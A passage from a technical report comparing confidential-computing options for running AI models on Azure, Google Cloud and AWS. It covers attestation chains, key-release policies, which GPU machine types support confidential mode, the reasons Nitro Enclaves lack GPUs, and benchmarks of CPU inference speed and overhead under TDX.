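This partly closes the gap that Eisoldt and colleagues described, in which the SEV-SNP measurement covers only the virtual firmware. A verifier can now see which kernel started, but the evidence comes from Microsoft's virtual TPM. AMD's processor attests only to the layer below.

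If the hospital uses Azure's own services for the rest, it can release a key in five steps:

1. Software in the VM collects the AMD report and the virtual TPM's signed record.
2. It sends both to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a service that checks them and returns a signed token describing the VM.
3. It fetches the GPU's report and has NVIDIA's verifier check it.
4. It presents the Azure token to Azure Key Vault, where the hospital has stored its key with a release policy, a list of conditions the token must meet.
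5. If the token meets them, Key Vault encrypts the key so that only this VM can decrypt it.

The third step is easy to leave out, but a release policy that checks only the Azure token would release the key even if the GPU were unprotected. To prevent this, the hospital can have its own key server require both results, or it can put a program in the VM that requests the key only after the GPU passes. The second method works only if the release policy also checks that the VM started with that program, because otherwise a host could start an image without it.

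The hospital should also tie the GPU's report to the VM. On Azure the paravisor has already used the AMD report's free bytes for the virtual TPM's key, so the simplest way is to include a hash of the GPU's report in a statement that the virtual TPM signs.

A confidential VM that restarts during an outage may be unable to reach the remote attestation or key service, and so unable to open its disk. In November 2026 Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* announced a preview of "local sealing", which lets a VM restore its encrypted state without contacting either service. The preview covers Azure's sixth-generation Intel machines, which have no GPUs.

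### Which parts of Azure the customer still trusts

SEV-SNP keeps Azure's hypervisor out of the VM's memory, but it does not keep out Microsoft's software that runs inside the VM.

| Microsoft component | Where it runs | What a hostile version could do | Can the customer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware, paravisor and virtual TPM | Inside the VM | Read the VM's memory or sign a false start-up record | No |
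| Azure Attestation | Outside the VM | Approve a VM that should fail | Yes, by checking the evidence itself |
| Azure Key Vault | Outside the VM | Release a key to the wrong machine | Yes, by running its own key server |
| Hypervisor and host software | Beneath the VM | Stop the VM or observe when it transfers data | No, but it cannot read private memory |

The first row lists the most serious problem. This firmware was closed source when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it, so a customer could not rebuild it and compute the expected measurement independently. The hospital can only check that Microsoft approves the measurement and whether the value has changed.

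A customer that worries about Microsoft still benefits from running its own verifier and key server. Microsoft then can't release the key by itself, and an attack would require altered code inside the VM. An organisation that mainly fears a rogue administrator or another tenant can reasonably use Azure's services, which is less work.

### Can any Blackwell machine on Azure run in confidential mode?

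Apparently none could as of early December 2026. The closest candidate is the NC RTX PRO 6000 BSE v6, which pairs one or two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with Intel Granite Rapids processors. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on this GPU, and the processor generation supports TDX, so the parts could in principle form a confidential machine.

Microsoft describes the machine as one for graphics, simulation and running models of under 70 billion weights, and doesn't mention confidential mode. The machine is also missing from the March 2026 list of confidential GPU machines. Microsoft later announced new sizes, including some with a quarter or half of a GPU, and a move from preview to general availability in West US2 and Southeast Asia, with more regions to follow in the third quarter of 2026. It didn't mention confidential computing in that update either. Customers should therefore treat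 the machine as an ordinary VM unless Microsoft confirms otherwise in writing.

Azure's larger Blackwell systems, the ND GB200 and ND GB300 machines, use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, which cannot run a confidential VM. Confidential computing on these machines would therefore require the bare-metal mode that NVIDIA launched in October 2026.

NVIDIA's announcement of that mode named Azure, but this is not evidence that a customer could rent a confidential GB200 or GB300 from Azure. Jiemian News reports that Google Cloud was extending support to a specific product, its A4X Max machines with GB300 racks. Azure appears in a more general list of providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, along with CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. Azure's H100 machine alone would qualify it for that list.

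A month later, on 19 November, NVIDIA's Salvator (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* that the two companies were still "collaborating to extend" confidential computing to bare-metal and rack-scale systems.

Microsoft has shown part of what a faster confidential GPU machine would need. On 18 November 2026, at its Ignite conference, it demonstrated trusted I/O between a confidential VM and Azure Boost, Microsoft's hardware for networking and storage. The connection reached 400 gigabits per second, ten times the network limit of the NCCads, because data no longer had to go through a bounce buffer. The demonstration used Intel's sixth-generation Xeon, which the RTX PRO 6000 machines also use, but it connected a network device, not a GPU.

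### The Vera Rubin preview

Microsoft appears to be skipping Blackwell for its next confidential GPU system. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* announced a technology preview of Confidential Bare Metal Instances on the Vera Rubin NVL72. Microsoft describes the preview as a step "toward future confidential AI offerings", so it is too early to plan a production service around it.

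As in NVIDIA's bare-metal mode, the customer trusts its own host software but not the owner of the infrastructure. Microsoft's design also excludes from the trust boundary the UEFI firmware that starts the server and the controller that administrators use to manage it remotely. Both usually have great power over a server. To exclude the UEFI firmware, the machine uses a dynamic root of trust for measurement. The processor begins a fresh, protected chain of measurements after the firmware has run, so the customer's evidence does not depend on the firmware's integrity.

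That could make the system less dependent on Microsoft's code than the H100 machine, where the paravisor runs beneath the customer's operating system with more privileges. But the customer has to secure an entire host.

Microsoft designed its Ignite demonstration around one node with four Rubin GPUs, a small part of the 72-GPU rack. A program first collects three kinds of evidence:

- a platform token with measurements of the platform's firmware
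- a tenant token with measurements of the host's kernel
- a report from each of the four GPUs with its firmware and configuration

A small verifier on the machine checks the signatures and confirms that the two tokens belong together. It also compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's values and checks that all four GPUs are in bare-metal confidential mode. The machine then loads a model with 397 billion weights, split evenly across the GPUs, and answers a prompt. The model would not fit on an NCCads machine even at half a byte per weight.

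The demonstration does not test the hardest parts of a commercial service. The verifier runs on the machine it is checking, but a customer would want it to run elsewhere. The demonstration also uses a single node, so it does not test whether the protection works across a whole rack.

Azure has a separate preview of ordinary VMs on Vera Rubin, which Salvator reports was expanding at the same time. Access to those VMs does not include the bare-metal confidential mode.

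| Azure machine | CPU | Confidential mode in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NCCads H100 v5 | AMD EPYC | Generally available since 24 September 2024 |
| NC RTX PRO 6000 BSE v6 | Intel Xeon 6 | None listed |
| ND GB200 and GB300 | NVIDIA Grace | None listed |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA Vera | Technology preview since 17 November 2026, bare metal only |

### Managed services

Many customers would rather send prompts to a finished service than run a GPU machine. Microsoft developed such a service and describes it in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*. The service's first model was Whisper, which turns speech into text. OpenAI, which developed Whisper, helped test it on the H100 machines.

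In this service the user's software encrypts each request with a public key before sending it. Only confidential GPU machines that have passed attestation can obtain the matching private key. The gateways and load balancers along the way handle only ciphertext.

A managed service is harder to trust, however, because Microsoft both owns the hardware and operates the software. A hospital that rents an NCCads machine can choose what runs above the paravisor, but if it uses the managed service, it needs evidence that Microsoft's own program does not log its recordings.

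Microsoft introduced confidential inferencing as a preview in September 2024. Its status in December 2026 is unclear, so customers would need to ask Microsoft whether it is still open and which models it covers before relying on it.

Two other managed products could be mistaken for a replacement. Confidential nodes for Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, became generally available in November 2026 for one operating system, Azure Container Linux, but they run on Intel TDX machines without GPUs. Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models, added support that month for deploying a customer's own model weights. Salvator's account of that feature doesn't mention confidential computing, so those weights may not run on a confidential GPU.

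The dependable option in December 2026 is therefore to build a service on NCCads machines or buy one from a software company that has done so. Edgeless Systems, for example, developed a framework for serving language models on these machines during the preview. A customer who buys a service has to check the supplier's code as well, and the service still runs on top of Microsoft's paravisor.

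## Which confidential GPU machines does Google Cloud offer?

Google Cloud offers two confidential GPU machines, each with a single GPU. The a3-highgpu-1g pairs an H100 with an Intel processor, and the newer g4-standard-48 pairs an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell with an AMD processor. The G4 is much easier to get, but the A3 has stronger protection on the CPU side. In October 2026, Google and NVIDIA also announced plans for a confidential machine the size of a rack.

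| | a3-highgpu-1g | g4-standard-48 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Fourth-generation Intel Xeon ("Sapphire Rapids") | Fifth-generation AMD EPYC ("Turin") |
| CPU-side protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV |
| GPU | One H100 with 80 GB | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell with 96 GB |
| General availability | 31 July 2025 | 7 August 2026 |
| Zones in August 2026 | 3 | 36 |
| Reservations | No | Yes |
| Live migration | No | No |
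| Clusters of several machines | No | No |
| Recommended systems | Ubuntu 22.04, Container-Optimized OS 113 | Ubuntu 24.04, Container-Optimized OS 125 |

### The A3: an H100 with Intel TDX

Google announced confidential A3 machines in April 2024, and Lugani and Porter (2024), in *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*, promised a private preview later that year. An editor's note on their post dates the preview to October 2024, but Google Cloud's *release notes* give 25 April 2025. Google probably opened the preview to invited customers in October and more widely in April.

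The 2024 announcement also mentioned Protected PCIe, an NVIDIA mode that lets one confidential VM use all eight GPUs of a Hopper server. Google hasn't listed such a machine. In August 2026, the one-GPU size was still the only confidential A3 in Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*.

The machine is available in three zones, which are separate sites within Google's regions: europe-west4-c in the Netherlands, us-central1-a in Iowa and us-east5-a in Ohio. Young and Lugani listed the same three zones in *From clicks to clusters* when the machine became generally available, so Google added none in the following year. Only one of the zones is in Europe, so a European hospital that wants a backup machine at a second site would have to put it in the United States or choose a different machine.

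Several other limits affect how a customer would run a service on the A3:

- Google doesn't support joining these machines into a cluster, so a model has to fit on one H100. At two bytes per weight, 40 billion weights fill its memory completely.
- Customers can't reserve capacity. A hospital that switches its machine off overnight to save money may find none free in the morning.
- Google can't move the running VM to another server during maintenance. As on Azure, the customer has to plan for restarts, each followed by a new attestation.
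- TDX machines accept only one type of network disk, Balanced Persistent Disk, and the only ones with fast local disks belong to a different series without GPUs.

Customers also can't convert an existing VM. They have to turn on the Confidential VM service when they create a new VM, which takes a few clicks under the Security tab in the web console. Young and Lugani say that most AI software then runs without code changes.

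For an A3 with a GPU, Google supports only the two operating system images in the table, even though others are tagged as compatible with TDX. The operating system can also break attestation. From 20 June 2025, confidential VMs with TDX or SEV-SNP could no longer perform remote attestation if they ran Ubuntu 25.04 or SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7. A hospital using either version would have had a working VM that couldn't obtain its keys. Google told customers to go back to earlier versions.

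### The G4: a Blackwell GPU in many more places

Google first released the G4, a machine for graphics and AI, without confidential computing. *The G4 VM is GA* (Kim and Vu, 2025) announced its general availability in October 2025. Google opened a preview of the confidential version on 16 June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 August.

The confidential G4 is available in 36 zones across 19 regions, including London, Berlin, Milan, Finland, Mumbai, Delhi, Singapore and Jakarta. A German hospital that has to keep patient data in the country could therefore use the G4 but not the A3. Some regions, including Berlin, have only one zone with the confidential G4, so a backup machine would have to be in the same zone or in another country.

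Google also sells the G4 in more ways. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists on-demand use, reservations, Flex Start and Spot. Flex Start queues a request until a machine becomes free. Spot machines are cheaper, but Google can take them back at short notice. A hospital could reserve one G4 for its doctors' questions and use Spot machines to process old records, since that job can stop and resume.

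The G4's GPU has somewhat more memory than the H100 and, unlike the H100, encrypts the traffic to it.

### The G4 uses SEV, not SEV-SNP

The G4 is weaker on the CPU side, where Google Cloud lists AMD SEV for both the preview and the general release. SEV is the older design, which encrypts a VM's memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Google treats SEV and SEV-SNP as separate options, though people sometimes use "SEV" for the whole family. In August 2026, Google supported SEV-SNP only on N2D, a general-purpose series with older AMD chips and no GPUs.

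This leaves the G4 open to attacks that SEV-SNP prevents. Lugani and Porter name two, replaying old data and remapping memory. For example, if the hospital's VM runs a web server with a public help page, a hostile hypervisor could remap the help page's address to the physical memory page that holds a patient's record. The memory controller would decrypt the record with the VM's own key, and the server would send it out in place of the help text. SEV-SNP's ownership table blocks this remapping.

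Attestation is also weaker with the original SEV, which measures a VM only as it starts. The running VM can't request a signed report from AMD's Secure Processor, which SEV-SNP allows. On its SEV machines, Google relies on a virtual TPM to record what the VM loads. Azure also uses a virtual TPM, but AMD's signed report covers that TPM's key. Google's SEV customers get no such report, so they have to trust Google that the virtual TPM is genuine.

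One customer's account suggests that the G4 may offer more than this. Andy Qin, chief executive of Vertebrae, whose product processes work discussions, told Google that his company needs "hardware-signed attestation" for both the CPU and the GPU and chose the G4 partly for that reason. The GPU's report carries a hardware signature, but Google doesn't explain in its announcement how the CPU would supply one under SEV. Customers who need a hardware-signed CPU report can ask Google for a sample and check whether the signature traces back to AMD or to Google.

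A valid GPU attestation report can't make up for weak CPU protection, because the VM handles all the data before the GPU does. SEV is still much better than no protection, since an attacker who only copies the VM's memory gets ciphertext. An organisation that worries mostly about leaks and careless staff could reasonably choose the G4. The A3 is the better choice for one that wants protection from a hostile Google or from an attacker who controls Google's hypervisor.

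Google hasn't said why it chose SEV over SEV-SNP, which Turin chips also support. Its other recent AMD machines, C3D and C4D, also come only with SEV, so it probably chose SEV because that is what it has prepared across its AMD servers. Google can pair Blackwell GPUs with TDX, as it does for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but no such machine was on its public list in August 2026.

### Quotas and allow-lists

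As on Azure, a customer needs quota before creating either machine, and on Google Cloud it must be GPU quota. During the A3's preview, quota didn't guarantee access. In *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user with GPU quota reports trying to create an a3-highgpu-1g in us-central1. The combination of machine and GPU was supported, but Google refused the request because an "experiment flag" was not on for that project. The user concluded that Google had to add the project to an allow-list and asked how to apply.

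This is one undated complaint about a preview, and the allow-list should have ended with general availability. Still, meeting every published requirement may not be enough to get access to future previews. Young and Lugani advise customers to plan capacity early with their Google account team, which seems sensible because the machine is offered in three zones and doesn't support reservations.

### Confidential Kubernetes nodes

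Customers can run containers on confidential GPUs through Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed version of Kubernetes. Confidential GKE Nodes with an H100 became generally available in 2025. They work in GKE Standard, where the customer manages the machines, and in Autopilot, where Google does. Lugani and Narjala announced a preview of G4 nodes in June 2026.

Each node is one confidential VM that all its pods share, so anyone with administrative rights on the node can see into every pod, which is not the case with confidential containers.

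Google also runs the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that controls which containers each node starts. If a node accepts any instruction from the control plane, the control plane could make it start a container that copies data. The hospital can limit this risk by having its key server release keys only to a particular program, but the server then needs evidence about the program as well as the node.

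### Confidential Space

Confidential Space provides evidence of that kind. Google designed it for organisations that want to compute on combined data without showing the data to each other or to Google. Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on both of their collections of scans:

1. They agree on a training program and package it as a container. Each hospital notes the container's cryptographic fingerprint.
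2. Each hospital encrypts its scans and attaches a condition to the key: release it only to a Confidential Space machine that is running the container with this fingerprint.
3. An operator, who may work for either hospital or for a third company, starts the machine with an operating-system image from Google. The software records what it loads in the run-time measurement registers that TDX provides.
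4. Google Cloud Attestation, Google's verification service, checks the measurements and issues a signed token.
5. Each hospital's key service checks the token and releases the key, and the program decrypts both sets of scans inside the machine.

The operator of an ordinary confidential VM can usually log in and read the data. Confidential Space removes the need to trust the operator, because the production image doesn't allow logins and the keys go only to the agreed program. The hospitals still have to check that program for leaks.

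Confidential Space supported only AMD machines until 2025, when Google added TDX ones. H100 support was in preview then and became generally available in June 2026, according to Lugani and Narjala, who mention no support for the G4's GPU. Joint training in Confidential Space therefore depends on the A3, which is available in three zones and has one GPU per machine. That is enough to fine-tune a modest model but far too little to train a large one from scratch.

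### Who checks the evidence

If a customer relies on Google Cloud Attestation, Google both runs the machine and judges whether it is safe. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, separates these roles. Intel added a free tier in 2025, and in June 2026 the service became generally available as a verifier for Confidential Space. The hospitals in the example could then make the release of their keys depend on a token from Intel, so Google couldn't release the keys by approving a machine that should have failed verification.

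| Verifier | What it checks | Who could approve a bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Attestation | The VM and, in Confidential Space, the program | Google |
| Intel Trust Authority | The same, from TDX evidence | Intel |
| NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service | The GPU | NVIDIA |
| The customer's own verifier | Whatever the customer programs it to check | The customer, by mistake |

Even with Intel's service, Google remains in the trusted computing base because its virtual firmware still runs inside the VM. That firmware was closed source when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it. Using Intel's service also concentrates trust in Intel, which makes the processor, writes the TDX module and signs the evidence that the service checks.

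On the G4, the hospital can't use TDX evidence because the processor comes from AMD. On either machine, it also has to verify the GPU and link that result to the processor's. Lugani and Narjala describe Intel's service as checking the Confidential Space environment and don't mention the GPU, so a customer should confirm that the token covers the GPU before relying on it alone.

### Encrypting prompts all the way to the model

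In June 2026 Google released the Prompt Encryption SDKs, open-source software that keeps a prompt encrypted through any load balancer until it is inside the confidential VM. One part goes into the app on the doctor's laptop and the other into the program that serves the model inside the VM.

The two parts open an attested TLS session. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, but a normal TLS certificate shows only which website the laptop has reached. In an attested session, the laptop also receives evidence of the hardware and software at the other end and sends the prompt only if that evidence is acceptable. The answer returns through the same session.

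Someone still has to decide which software is acceptable and update that decision whenever the server changes. If the company that runs the model also writes the app, it could ship a version that sends a copy of each prompt elsewhere. A hospital can avoid this by building the app from the published code or having someone independent inspect it. On a G4, the session is also less trustworthy because the laptop relies on SEV's weak attestation to check the VM.

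### The plan for A4X Max

Both machines on sale limit a customer to one protected GPU, which rules out the largest models. Google's A4X Max could remove this limit. It is based on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs with 36 Grace CPUs. Google was shipping the non-confidential version in October 2025, according to *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* (Lohmeyer, 2025). By April 2026, NVIDIA reported that OpenAI was using that version to run models for ChatGPT and that Thinking Machines Lab was training on it.

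The confidential version would use bare-metal mode, in which the customer runs the host software. This suits a company with model weights to protect, such as OpenAI, better than a hospital, because few hospitals want to secure and operate a 72-GPU rack.

Reports of the October 2026 announcement leave it unclear whether customers can already use confidential computing on A4X Max. Jiemian News wrote on 21 October that Google Cloud was extending support to A4X Max, which may mean that it was already available. A day later, ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that Google "will become" one of the first providers to offer rack-scale confidential computing on bare metal. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) also used the future tense on 27 October. Neither of the two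 later reports gave a date.

Both outlets gave November as the launch date for A5X, Google's machine based on the Vera Rubin NVL72, but they linked the confidential offer to A4X Max, not A5X. Google Cloud's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (2026) promotes "advanced Confidential Computing capabilities" in the same entry as A5X but doesn't say which machines have them. Renting an A5X may therefore not include confidential mode, even though NVIDIA designed the hardware for it.

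As of early December 2026, Google didn't appear to be selling a confidential A4X Max. Customers could buy confidential A3 and G4 machines, but a company that needed a confidential rack would have to ask Google about early access.

### Google's own AI chips

Google also rents out its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but customers can't attach them to Confidential VMs. Google Cloud stated this in August 2026, and TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on 15 November that the restriction was still in the documentation. A customer with software written for TPUs would therefore have to move it to NVIDIA GPUs to get confidential mode.

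On 9 November, Google announced the TPU 8tx, an addition to its eighth generation of TPUs, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). The TPU 8tx is a confidential system that combines an existing TPU with AMD's Turin processors. AMD says that the CPU checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. If the system works as described, it would avoid the bounce buffer that NVIDIA's GPUs were still using in mid-2026. Each TPU has 216 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as either of Google's confidential GPUs.

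AMD and Google again name SEV as the CPU technology for the 8tx, but they may mean the whole SEV family, since AMD's trusted I/O technology, SEV-TIO, builds on SEV-SNP. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished and cites a report linking the choice of processor to Google's qualification schedule for 2027. Before planning around the 8tx, a customer would want to know when it goes on sale, which version of SEV it uses and who can verify its attestation.

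## Why can AWS Nitro Enclaves not run GPU workloads?

Unlike the confidential VMs on Azure and Google Cloud, an AWS Nitro Enclave can't use a GPU because it has only processor cores, memory and one local connection to the virtual machine that created it. Any GPU in the server stays with that virtual machine. AWS launched Nitro Enclaves in 2020 so that customers could process secrets out of reach of their own administrators. It chose to extend attestation to its ordinary machines rather than add GPUs to enclaves. An enclave can still run AI models on its CPU cores, which is slow for large models but can work well for small ones.

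### How a customer creates an enclave

AWS rents out VMs, which it calls instances, through its EC2 service. Its modern servers use the Nitro System, a combination of custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor that AWS designed. A customer creates an enclave by splitting off part of an instance as a second VM, and the original instance is then called the parent. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, the enclave has its own operating-system kernel, and no program or user on the parent can reach its memory or cores.

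The process, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* covers in detail, has five steps:

1. The customer packages a program with a small Linux system in one image file and notes the file's cryptographic fingerprint.
2. An administrator on the parent sets aside whole physical cores and at least 64 mebibytes of memory. The parent has to keep its first core.
3. The Nitro hypervisor takes these cores and this memory away from the parent and starts the enclave on them.
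4. The hypervisor computes the fingerprint of the image it loaded and puts it in a signed attestation document.
5. A key server compares the two fingerprints and releases a key if they match. The customer can use AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) or run its own server.

According to QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the manual for an open-source program that can start enclaves, an enclave consists of memory, virtual processors and a channel called vsock. Programs use vsock much like a network connection, but it reaches only the parent. The enclave has no network card or disk, and nobody can log in to it.

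Anything the enclave needs from outside therefore has to pass through the parent. To get a key from KMS, for example, the enclave uses a relay program on the parent. The enclave and KMS encrypt their session, so the relay handles only ciphertext. An AI model can enter the same way, as an encrypted file that the enclave decrypts in its own memory. Because the enclave has no disk, it has to load the model again after every restart.

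Confidential VMs are meant mainly to keep out the cloud provider, while Nitro Enclaves add protection from the customer's own staff and software. According to AWS's *Confidential computing*, an enclave has the same protection from AWS staff as an ordinary instance.

### Why the enclave can't borrow the parent's GPU

An enclave cannot use its parent machine's GPU because it receives only CPU cores and memory from the parent. The GPU remains attached directly to the parent. Customers can still create enclaves on GPU machines. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* (2025), a guide for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists the P5 family, which has H100s, and several other GPU families among the permitted parents.

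The GPU is attached to the parent instance, which is outside the enclave's trust boundary. AWS excludes the parent because enclaves are mainly meant to protect data from the parent's users and software.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example creates an enclave on an H100 machine so that its own administrators can't read patient records. To have the GPU summarise a record, the program in the enclave would have to decrypt it and send it over vsock to a program on the parent, which would copy it to the GPU. Any administrator of the parent could then read the record. Encrypting it before sending wouldn't help, because an ordinary GPU needs plaintext, so the program on the parent would have to decrypt it. A company that wanted to hide its model weights from the hospital would have the same problem.

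NVIDIA's confidential mode could in principle close this gap, but AWS does not offer it for enclaves. The enclave would hold the GPU's session keys, as a confidential VM normally does, and the parent instance would relay only ciphertext. NVIDIA's driver would have to run inside the enclave and control the GPU through vsock, and NVIDIA supports confidential VMs that use SEV-SNP or TDX, not Nitro Enclaves.

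### Why AWS didn't add GPUs to enclaves

At re:Invent 2025, AWS's annual conference, a presenter said that AI customers wanted GPUs, storage and more bandwidth without having to change their code. The presenter added that the lack of a network was "starting to create some friction points", according to Kazuya's automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

William Yap, the AWS product manager responsible for confidential computing, said the company hadn't added these features because each one would make an enclave "start to look more like an instance". AWS therefore brought the enclave's attestation to ordinary instances. EC2 Instance Attestation lets an instance, including one with GPUs, prove which software image it booted.

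Alex Graf, a principal engineer at AWS, said in another talk that Kazuya transcribed that keeping enclaves small makes them much easier to audit. An enclave has only a CPU, memory and vsock, so an auditor has to examine just one channel through which data could leave. A network card would add firewall rules to the audit, and a disk would add stored files that someone on the parent might alter. A GPU would add a large driver and a second processor with its own memory and firmware.

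AWS's argument is persuasive for an enclave with a GPU, a network and a disk, which would be almost the same as an ordinary instance, but less so for an enclave that adds only a GPU. Such an enclave would still be much more restricted than an instance, and it could load its model over vsock. Yap didn't discuss this option, so the decision looks like a product choice rather than a technical necessity. It also leaves customers to remove logins and other ways into an ordinary instance themselves.

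AWS doesn't appear to have changed course since. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president, still presents enclaves as a place for sensitive data and attestable instance images as the option for AI. AWS announced new machines with Rubin GPUs and a seventh generation of Nitro cards on 1 December 2026, but the account in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) mentions no GPU support for enclaves.

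### How fast can a CPU generate text?

Without a GPU, an enclave has to run a model on its CPU cores. For large models, memory speed is usually the main obstacle.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To generate a token for a single user, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory once. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

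Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. In the Intel servers that Chrapek and colleagues used, each processor has eight memory modules. Each module can make 4,800 million 8-byte transfers per second, so the total is about 307 gigabytes per second. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reaches about 3,350 gigabytes per second.

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The CPU can therefore generate at most about 4 tokens per second (307 GB/s ÷ 70 GB), and the H100 at most about 48 (3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB).

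| Model | Size of weights | CPU limit, tokens per second | H100 limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, one byte each | 4 GB | 77 | 838 |
| 7 billion weights, two bytes each | 14 GB | 22 | 239 |
| 70 billion weights, one byte each | 70 GB | 4 | 48 |

Chrapek and colleagues expect a model to produce text at least as fast as a person reads, which they take to be 200 milliseconds per word. The CPU in the example needs at least 228 milliseconds per token on the largest model, so a doctor would read faster than the answer appeared. On the 4-billion-weight model, the same CPU could produce text much faster than the doctor reads.

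The true speed would be lower than these limits, which are calculated from the memory's full rated speed. Real programs don't quite reach that speed. The limits also leave out the model's working data, which the processor has to read along with the weights and which grows as a conversation gets longer.

A mixture-of-experts model can still beat the limit because it uses only some of its weights for each token, so the processor doesn't have to read them all. Speculative decoding can also beat it, by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass. The speed of reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic, because the processor can handle many of the prompt's tokens at once.

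An enclave can't raise the limit by using both processors in a two-processor server. According to the Linux kernel documentation, its cores and memory must come from the same NUMA node, which is usually one processor and its attached memory. If other customers' instances share that processor, the enclave may get only part of the bandwidth.

Batching, or serving several requests together, raises total output but not the speed of each answer. With 16 requests, the processor reads the weights once and uses them to generate 16 tokens, one for each request. The CPU's limit on the 70-gigabyte model rises to about 70 tokens per second in total, while each user still gets about 4. Larger batches raise total output until the processor reaches its arithmetic limit, which is far higher on a GPU than on a CPU.

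The usefulness of a large model on a CPU therefore depends partly on how soon someone needs the output. With a batch size of 16, the machine could produce up to 2 million tokens of summaries from the hospital's old records in eight hours overnight, but it would frustrate a doctor who wanted an immediate answer.

### How much does protection slow a CPU down?

The bandwidth limit applies to any CPU, protected or not. If the protection also added a lot of overhead, CPU-only TEEs would be of little use for machine learning. Chrapek and colleagues tested whether it does by running complete Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, in two Intel TEEs: TDX and the older SGX, which protects a single program. The processors had Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that speed up the matrix arithmetic in language models.

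| Set-up | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VM, one processor | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
| Confidential H100 | 4.4–7.5% |

The single-processor CPU figures compare each set-up with the same machine running without a VM or TEE, so part of TDX's overhead comes from using a VM at all. Compared with an ordinary VM, TDX added 3 to 7% overhead. The H100 figure compares Azure's confidential machine with the ordinary version of that machine.

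On one processor, every set-up generated tokens well within the 200-millisecond standard. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 and Qwen, had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%.

The choice of software affected speed much more than turning on TDX did. The fastest option was Intel's extension to PyTorch, a common AI framework. In a test without protection, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, was 50% slower, and Hugging Face's library was 100% slower.

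AMX sped up the model by only 1 to 4% for small batches but by hundreds of percent for large ones, and it also reduced TDX's overhead. Larger batches reduced the overhead too, from 7–10% to 4–7% with 16-bit weights. Memory encryption is a major cause of the overhead, so the overhead shrinks when the processor spends more of its time on arithmetic.

Results were much worse when a model needed both processors. The 70-billion-parameter model didn't fit in one processor's memory, and under TDX it missed the 200-millisecond standard. The hardware has to encrypt data that crosses between the processors, and Intel's TEE software also didn't keep data close to the cores that used it. SGX placed memory so badly that its overhead reached 230%.

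The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) concludes that 70-billion-weight models need GPU TEEs because CPUs lack the memory bandwidth. That rule is reasonable for a chatbot but too strict for work that can run overnight.

### When was the CPU cheaper than a confidential GPU?

A confidential H100 is much faster than a CPU but costs more per hour. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using Google Cloud's discounted spot prices.

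For one short request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to 100% more per token than a CPU with TDX. The gap shrank as the batch grew and disappeared at 128 requests. A GPU serving one user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, but the customer pays for all of it. CPU machines come in smaller sizes, and using more than 32 cores brought little benefit in the tests.

The GPU's relative cost fell even faster as inputs got longer. With four requests at a time, doubling the input length took the GPU from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper. A hospital that classifies short messages might therefore save money with a CPU, but one that summarises long case histories probably wouldn't.

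The CPU may also do better when a model is too large for the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research in which CPUs with AMX outperformed GPUs that had to fetch part of a model from main memory. Confidential mode makes this fetching even slower. Splitting the model across several single-GPU confidential VMs isn't an easy solution either, because data moves between them at only about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 on ordinary machines.

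CPUs also have a security advantage over the H100, because they encrypt their main memory and the H100 does not encrypt its own. The researchers consider a CPU a practical choice for a small model with strict security requirements.

The cost comparison covers only one small model, and spot prices change often. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, but the researchers published their configuration so that others can repeat the tests.

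The study didn't test Nitro Enclaves. The bandwidth limit also applies to them, but the measured overheads may not, because AWS isolates enclaves differently. A customer would also have to check that AMX works inside the enclave. Still, the results are good evidence that machine learning doesn't always need a GPU. With a model of around 7 billion weights, short inputs and few simultaneous users, a protected CPU can be fast enough and cheaper.

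### Jobs that suit an enclave

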